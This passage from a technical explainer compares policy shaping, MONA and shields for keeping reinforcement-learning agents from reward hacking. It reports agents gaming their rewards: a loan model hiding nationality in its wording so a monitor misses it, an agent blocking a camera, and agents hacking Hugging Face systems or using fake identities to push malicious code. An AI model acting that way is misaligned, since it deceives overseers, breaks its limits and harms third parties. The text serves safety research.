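Most of the improvement came from training agents on approval without regard to later rewards. These agents moved the blocks if they came across them but did not seek them out. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. Its guarantee holds only if tampering adds the same amount to the approval whichever action the agent asks about. A robot that could persuade the gardener to approve only of crossing flower beds would violate this condition. The approval also came from a network trained on the true reward, so the experiment did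 not test a supervisor who misjudges actions.

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, applies a similar idea to exploits that take several steps. At each step the agent maximises

immediate reward + the overseer's approval of the action

and ignores all later rewards. The overseer looks ahead and approves actions that seem likely to help. An agent therefore has no reason to set up an exploit now in order to profit from it later, unless the overseer approves of the setup.

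In one test, Farquhar and colleagues trained a language model to handle invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. The correct decision matched nationality in every case but matched the applicant's cash flow in only 70%, so the model could score higher by using nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, while a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. With MONA, the model did not learn to do this, and its score was about the highest possible without knowing nationality.

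The researchers found similar results in two other experiments. In one, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but too easy, and code that failed on better tests. In the other, an agent in a small grid earned a point for pushing a block into a hole, after which a camera ended the game. An agent that planned far ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block and score twice, but the MONA agent did not.

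MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take only one step. The programming model could still write code that returned each test's expected answer without computing it. Reward hacking also returned when approval depended on results. In the loan task, the researchers based approval on how well a fixed copy of the decision-maker performed with each rewritten application. The model learned to again signal nationality through the tone of the text, because this improved the copy's decisions, which earned approval.

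Like MONA's overseer, a classifier in policy shaping can judge an action before its result is known. But policy shaping keeps the agent's long-term task reward, which gives the agent a reason to plan exploits over several steps. The classifier might approve each step separately, just as it can miss harm that builds up slowly. MONA removes the reason for such plans, but it also rules out good plans that the overseer doesn't understand.

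### Frontier models in 2026

Reward hacking also occurs in the most advanced commercial models. Wong and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic report of models cheating on machine-learning tasks by using the test data. They also mention two incidents for which reward hacking is one suggested explanation. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. In the other, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code. To apply policy shaping in such cases, a program would have to intercept every command before it ran and compare it with acceptable alternatives. The judge would need information about the agent's permissions and earlier actions, because copying a file may be harmless on one computer and theft on another. The agent must also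 be unable to change the judge or send commands that bypass it.

### A test with a planted exploit

To find out whether policy shaping prevents reward hacking, a designer can build a task with a known exploit and measure how often the agent uses it:

1. Plant an exploit that earns more than honest work and that a program can recognise with certainty. For the delivery robot, this could be scanning a parcel twice, since the scanner's log would show every case. Check that unshaped agents learn to use it. Also train agents on a version without the exploit, to find out how well an honest agent can do.
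2. Prepare two judges, one that has seen examples of the exploit and one that has not. If only the first works, the method stops exploits that the designer already knows about but may not stop new ones.
3. Count exploits with the log and not with either judge. People should also read a sample of the agent's behaviour, because it may find an exploit that nobody planted, as the Road Runner agent did.
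4. Apply each judge to an agent that has already learned the exploit and keep the agent's parameters fixed. Try several shaping strengths, starting from zero, and finish with a complete block on flagged actions. At each strength, record the number of exploits and the amount of honest work.
5. Train new agents with the judge in place from the start. Compare feedback applied to the choice of action with the same judge's feedback added to the reward, again at several strengths. Compare the two methods at settings where the agents do equal amounts of honest work.
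6. Throughout this training, measure the share of exploits that the judge detects. If the share falls, the agent is moving towards the judge's mistakes, even if the total number of exploits is still low. Continue well past the point where behaviour seems to settle.
7. Repeat the training with many random seeds. If none of ten agents learns the exploit, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. It takes 59 agents without a single failure to bring that limit below 5%.

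## What must be trained again when requirements change

Even a shaped agent that passes such a test may have to change later. The town might want the delivery robot to avoid dogs as well as flower beds, or decide that urgent medicines matter more than the lawn. It might send the robot to another park or replace it with a better agent. The work each change requires depends on whether the designer's feedback is stored in labels, a classifier, a critic or the agent's learned values.

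| Method | New value to respect | New priority among values | New task | New base agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | New labels wherever the value matters | New labels wherever the right action changes | New labels and a new agent | No new labels if states and actions stay the same |
| Classifier during training | New classifier, then train the agent again | Train the agent again with new weights | New agent; check the classifier | Train the new agent with the old classifier |
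| Classifier at deployment | New classifier; reset the strength | No training; reset the strengths | New agent; check the classifier | Keep the classifier; reset the strength |
| Long-term critic | New critic, usually from new runs | New critic from relabelled runs | New agent, new runs and new critic | New critic, usually from new runs |

### What can be reused

An Advise label records whether an action was right overall, but not why. Suppose the gardener has called crossing the flower bed "wrong" five times, because the flowers mattered more than a minute's delay. Once the robot carries urgent medicines, crossing may be right. But at a consistency of 0.8, the five old labels still divide the action's weight by 4⁵, or 1,024, and five new "right" labels would only cancel them. Deleting the old labels is quicker, but the designer must work out which ones depended on the old priority.

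A new agent can reuse the labels because they are attached to states and actions. Reuse is riskier if the teacher judged each action against how well the old agent usually performed, as people did when training virtual dogs in a study by MacGlashan and colleagues.

When a classifier is used at deployment, adding a value takes little work if someone has already labelled examples of it. The MACHIAVELLI games have labels for broken promises and vandalism, which Mujtaba and colleagues left out because they were less frequent. To cover broken promises, they would have to train one more classifier but could keep all ten base agents. Adding broken promises to the artificial conscience would also require retraining the ten agents.

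A designer may be able to change the penalties on a trained agent without retraining it if the learned Q-values don't include those penalties. But an agent that was almost never allowed to cross a flower bed has little experience of crossing one, so its Q-value for that action may be wrong.

A new classifier may also need a new threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.39 for their morality classifier but −1.92 for the wellbeing classifier, because their scores were on different scales. They chose both thresholds using hand-made annotations in the games, which a designer would not have for a new task.

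The fairness critic in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* predicts welfare under one set of weights, so it needs retraining when the weights change. If the town raises the weight on the better-off side from 0.5 to 0.9, one more parcel for that side adds 0.9 to welfare instead of 0.5. The program can recalculate every gain from the recorded parcel counts without sending the robot out again. It cannot do this if the town adds a concern that nobody measured, such as noise.

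A new base agent makes the critic's predictions unreliable, because the critic was trained to predict what happens when the old agent finishes the run. A designer could reuse the old runs by putting the new agent's probabilities into the critic's training target, but this would work only if both agents visit similar states.

### The cost of training

Mujtaba and colleagues limited their test to ten games because they used a single graphics processor, on which 50,000 training steps took several hours. Training a base agent and a conscience-trained agent for each game took a million steps in total.

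They could then test many settings without training another agent. Fifteen attributes, six shaping strengths and ten games make 900 combinations, all using the same ten base agents. Training a separate agent for each combination, at four hours per agent, would have taken 150 days. A designer who already knows the right settings saves much less time, since one version of the artificial conscience needs only ten training runs. Shaping also required training the fifteen classifiers, with five passes through the data for each.

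After Hendrycks and colleagues made the program more efficient, a 15,000-step run of *Zork I* without the morality classifier took 3.95 hours. At this rate, their 125 runs for each method would take 494 hours, or about three weeks on one machine. The real total was probably somewhat different, because they stopped some runs early and the classifier added work. Testing one new penalty on the five games they recommend for tuning, with five starting points per game, would take 25 runs, or about 99 hours.

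Siddique and colleagues list 500,000 training steps for the fairness critic and a million for each base agent. They don't give the number for the agents they trained for welfare from the start. If those agents also needed a million steps, the totals for several sets of fairness weights would be as follows.

| Sets of weights | Train an agent for each | Train one base agent and a critic for each |
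|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| 2 | 2 million | 2 million |
| 10 | 10 million | 6 million |

A designer who has no agent yet and needs only one set of weights would therefore do better to train an agent for welfare directly. If a suitable base agent already exists, training the critic takes half as many steps as training a new agent.

Steps are a rough measure of computation. The critic has three hidden layers of 256 units, while the part of the PPO agent that chooses actions has two layers of 128. The critic therefore has eight times as many connections between hidden layers, so each of its steps may take more computation.

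Siddique and colleagues write that retraining is often impractical, citing Mujtaba and colleagues. But Mujtaba and colleagues give a figure of several hours per agent and game, which many designers could spare. Neither team reports total computing times for both shaping and retraining, so their papers don't establish how much computing time shaping saves.

### The cost of judging every action

Shaping at deployment also requires running the classifiers while the agent acts. With 15 classifiers and four options, each decision requires 60 judgements. In a text game, the program can store the scores and reuse them whenever the same scene and options appear. A game with 2,000 scenes and four options in each would need at most 8,000 judgements per classifier, however often the agent played. A robot's camera rarely records exactly the same scene twice, so the robot would need new judgements for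 as long as it operated.

The agent can do some of this work while it is moving. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) presents a shield, which is a program that blocks dangerous actions. While the agent travels to the next place where it has to choose, the shield calculates the risk that each action will lead to a violation of a safety rule within a set number of steps. The calculation has no guaranteed time limit, so the agent must be able to wait if the result is late.

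This shield uses a model of how the agent and its surroundings move, so a new safety rule requires new calculations but no training. A designer can use it only if such a model exists and the rule can be written in formal logic, which is much easier for "do not collide" than for "do not deceive".

The designer can stop running the classifier after training only if the agent has learned to avoid the harm by itself. If the classifier acts only on the choice of action, the designer has to train the agent with it and also keep running it afterwards.

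### What happens when the feedback stops

Feedback that changes only the choice of action can leave the agent's preference for the unwanted action unchanged. If the 10-point penalty for crossing the flower bed is removed, the robot will again cross it 67% of the time, because its stored Q-values are still the same.

If a classifier or critic is applied to an agent with fixed parameters, removing it restores the agent's old behaviour without retraining. For example, suppose a classifier keeps a robot off a town's flower bed. The return of the old behaviour is useful if the town replaces the flower bed with paving, but dangerous if the classifier fails while the robot is running.

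If the agent is still learning, the outcome also depends on the learning rule. Suppose the discount factor is 0.5 and the gardener always makes the robot take the path. Q-learning still gives the step before the junction a value of 1, as if the robot could cross, while SARSA gives it 0.5.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes a correction that adds the missing 0.5, so that SARSA learns as if the policy had not changed. A designer who wants the gardener's influence to last should leave this correction out. Even then, SARSA only makes the junction less attractive. The robot gains no new experience of crossing, so the Q-value for crossing stays at 2, and the robot will still prefer to cross if it reaches the junction after the gardener has left.

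*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses what common learning algorithms do in the long run when a supervisor changes their actions. Some ignore the changes, while others try to avoid changes that lower their reward. This is a problem for the designer, because an algorithm that adapts to the gardener may learn to keep away from flower beds, or it may learn to cross them where the gardener cannot intervene.

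Advise does not change the reward, so a Q-learning agent's values will still favour any rewarded action that the teacher objects to. The teacher's old labels continue to affect every choice after the teacher leaves, until someone deletes them. COACH has a more lasting effect because it changes the policy's stored parameters, and the change remains unless further training reverses it.

The effect of removing a classifier that was used during training depends on whether its penalty entered the values the agent learned. Hendrycks and colleagues measured harm over the last 50 episodes of training, with the classifier still in place, so their scores don't show how the agents would have behaved without it.

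Könighofer and colleagues trained agents with and without shields to play a two-player version of the game Snake, then compared their final policies. The shielded agents always performed better during training, but in most experiments their final policies were less safe than those of agents trained without a shield.

An unshielded agent learns from the negative reward it receives when it does something unsafe. A shield that only blocks actions prevents this learning, so the agent may treat a dangerous action as harmless. Könighofer and colleagues also tried shields that gave the agent a negative reward for each blocked action, but these had the same problem in most experiments, possibly because the shielded agents had too little experience of dangerous situations. The researchers conclude that an agent trained with a shield probably still needs the shield after training.

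*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes gradually removing a shield that is too cautious, when an occasional mistake is unfortunate but not critical to safety. The program applies the shield with some probability and lowers that probability over time. At a probability of 0.9, one in ten forbidden choices goes through, and the agent receives the negative reward that follows.

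Gradually removing the classifier works only if the reward discourages the unwanted action. In the flower bed example, the designer would have to add a penalty to the reward first, or keep the classifier running.

### When the agent needs new skills

Shaping can change which actions an agent chooses, but an agent with fixed parameters cannot learn a new skill. Suppose the path around the flower bed leads to a latched gate that the robot has never learned to open. A classifier can make the robot take the path every time, but the robot will get stuck at the gate. Training it again with a penalty for crossing the flower bed would give it an incentive to practise opening the latch.

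Sometimes the agent has no acceptable route to learn. Mujtaba and colleagues built a viewer that shows each playthrough as a chain of scenes, marks violations in red, and lists the options the agent had. A designer can use it to find scenes where every option was a violation. More training would remove those violations only if the agent could learn to avoid the scenes. Otherwise, the designer may have to change the task.

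Shaping can also lead an agent into states it rarely visited in training, where its Q-values are little better than guesses. To check for this, a designer can start the unshaped agent in states the shaped agent reached and see whether it can finish the task. If it can't, further training from those states will probably help more than a better classifier.

A classifier may fail on new material. Mujtaba and colleagues tested their classifiers on games that differed substantially from the training games, and they warn that designers in other fields will need similarly varied data. Just checking an old classifier on a new task can take many hours of labeling. In the study's data, killings made up about one example in 200. At that rate, a designer would have to label 10,000 actions to find 50 killings, which would take about 28 hours at ten seconds per action. If the classifier detected 45 of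 the 50, the estimated detection rate of 90% would still be uncertain by about 8 percentage points.

### Choosing between retraining and shaping

Retraining is better when a requirement is permanent, the designer can put it into the reward, and the agent will run for a long time. The agent can then learn a new way to reach its goal, and in the text games retraining preserved far more of the agents' points than shaping did. Retraining can also fail, as it did for the A2C agent that harvested crops, and each new attempt requires another full training run.

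Shaping is more suitable when the designer cannot change the agent, or when a requirement is temporary or differs between users. Siddique and colleagues give as examples an agent that serves many clients with different ideas of fairness, and a new regulation that takes effect before anyone can retrain the agent. In the second case, the designer can use shaping at once and retrain later. Shaping can also help people compare several priorities before the designer trains an agent for one of them.

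A designer who needs stronger protection can train the agent to meet the requirement and keep a classifier in place afterwards. The Snake results support this, but averaging is a poor way to combine the two. At α = 0.8, it removed nearly all the benefit of earlier conscience training. Shaped agents with and without that training had the same total violations, 96.4, and both earned about 13% of the points.

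A penalty that applies only above a threshold would rarely change a well-trained agent's choices. Suppose the agent chooses a harmful action in 1% of cases, and the classifier stops 90% of harmful actions in general. The rate would fall to 0.1% if the classifier detected this agent's harmful actions as well as it detects others. But if the agent was trained against the same classifier, it may have learned to choose harmful actions that the classifier misses. The designer should therefore use a different classifier at deployment and test it on the trained agent's mistakes.
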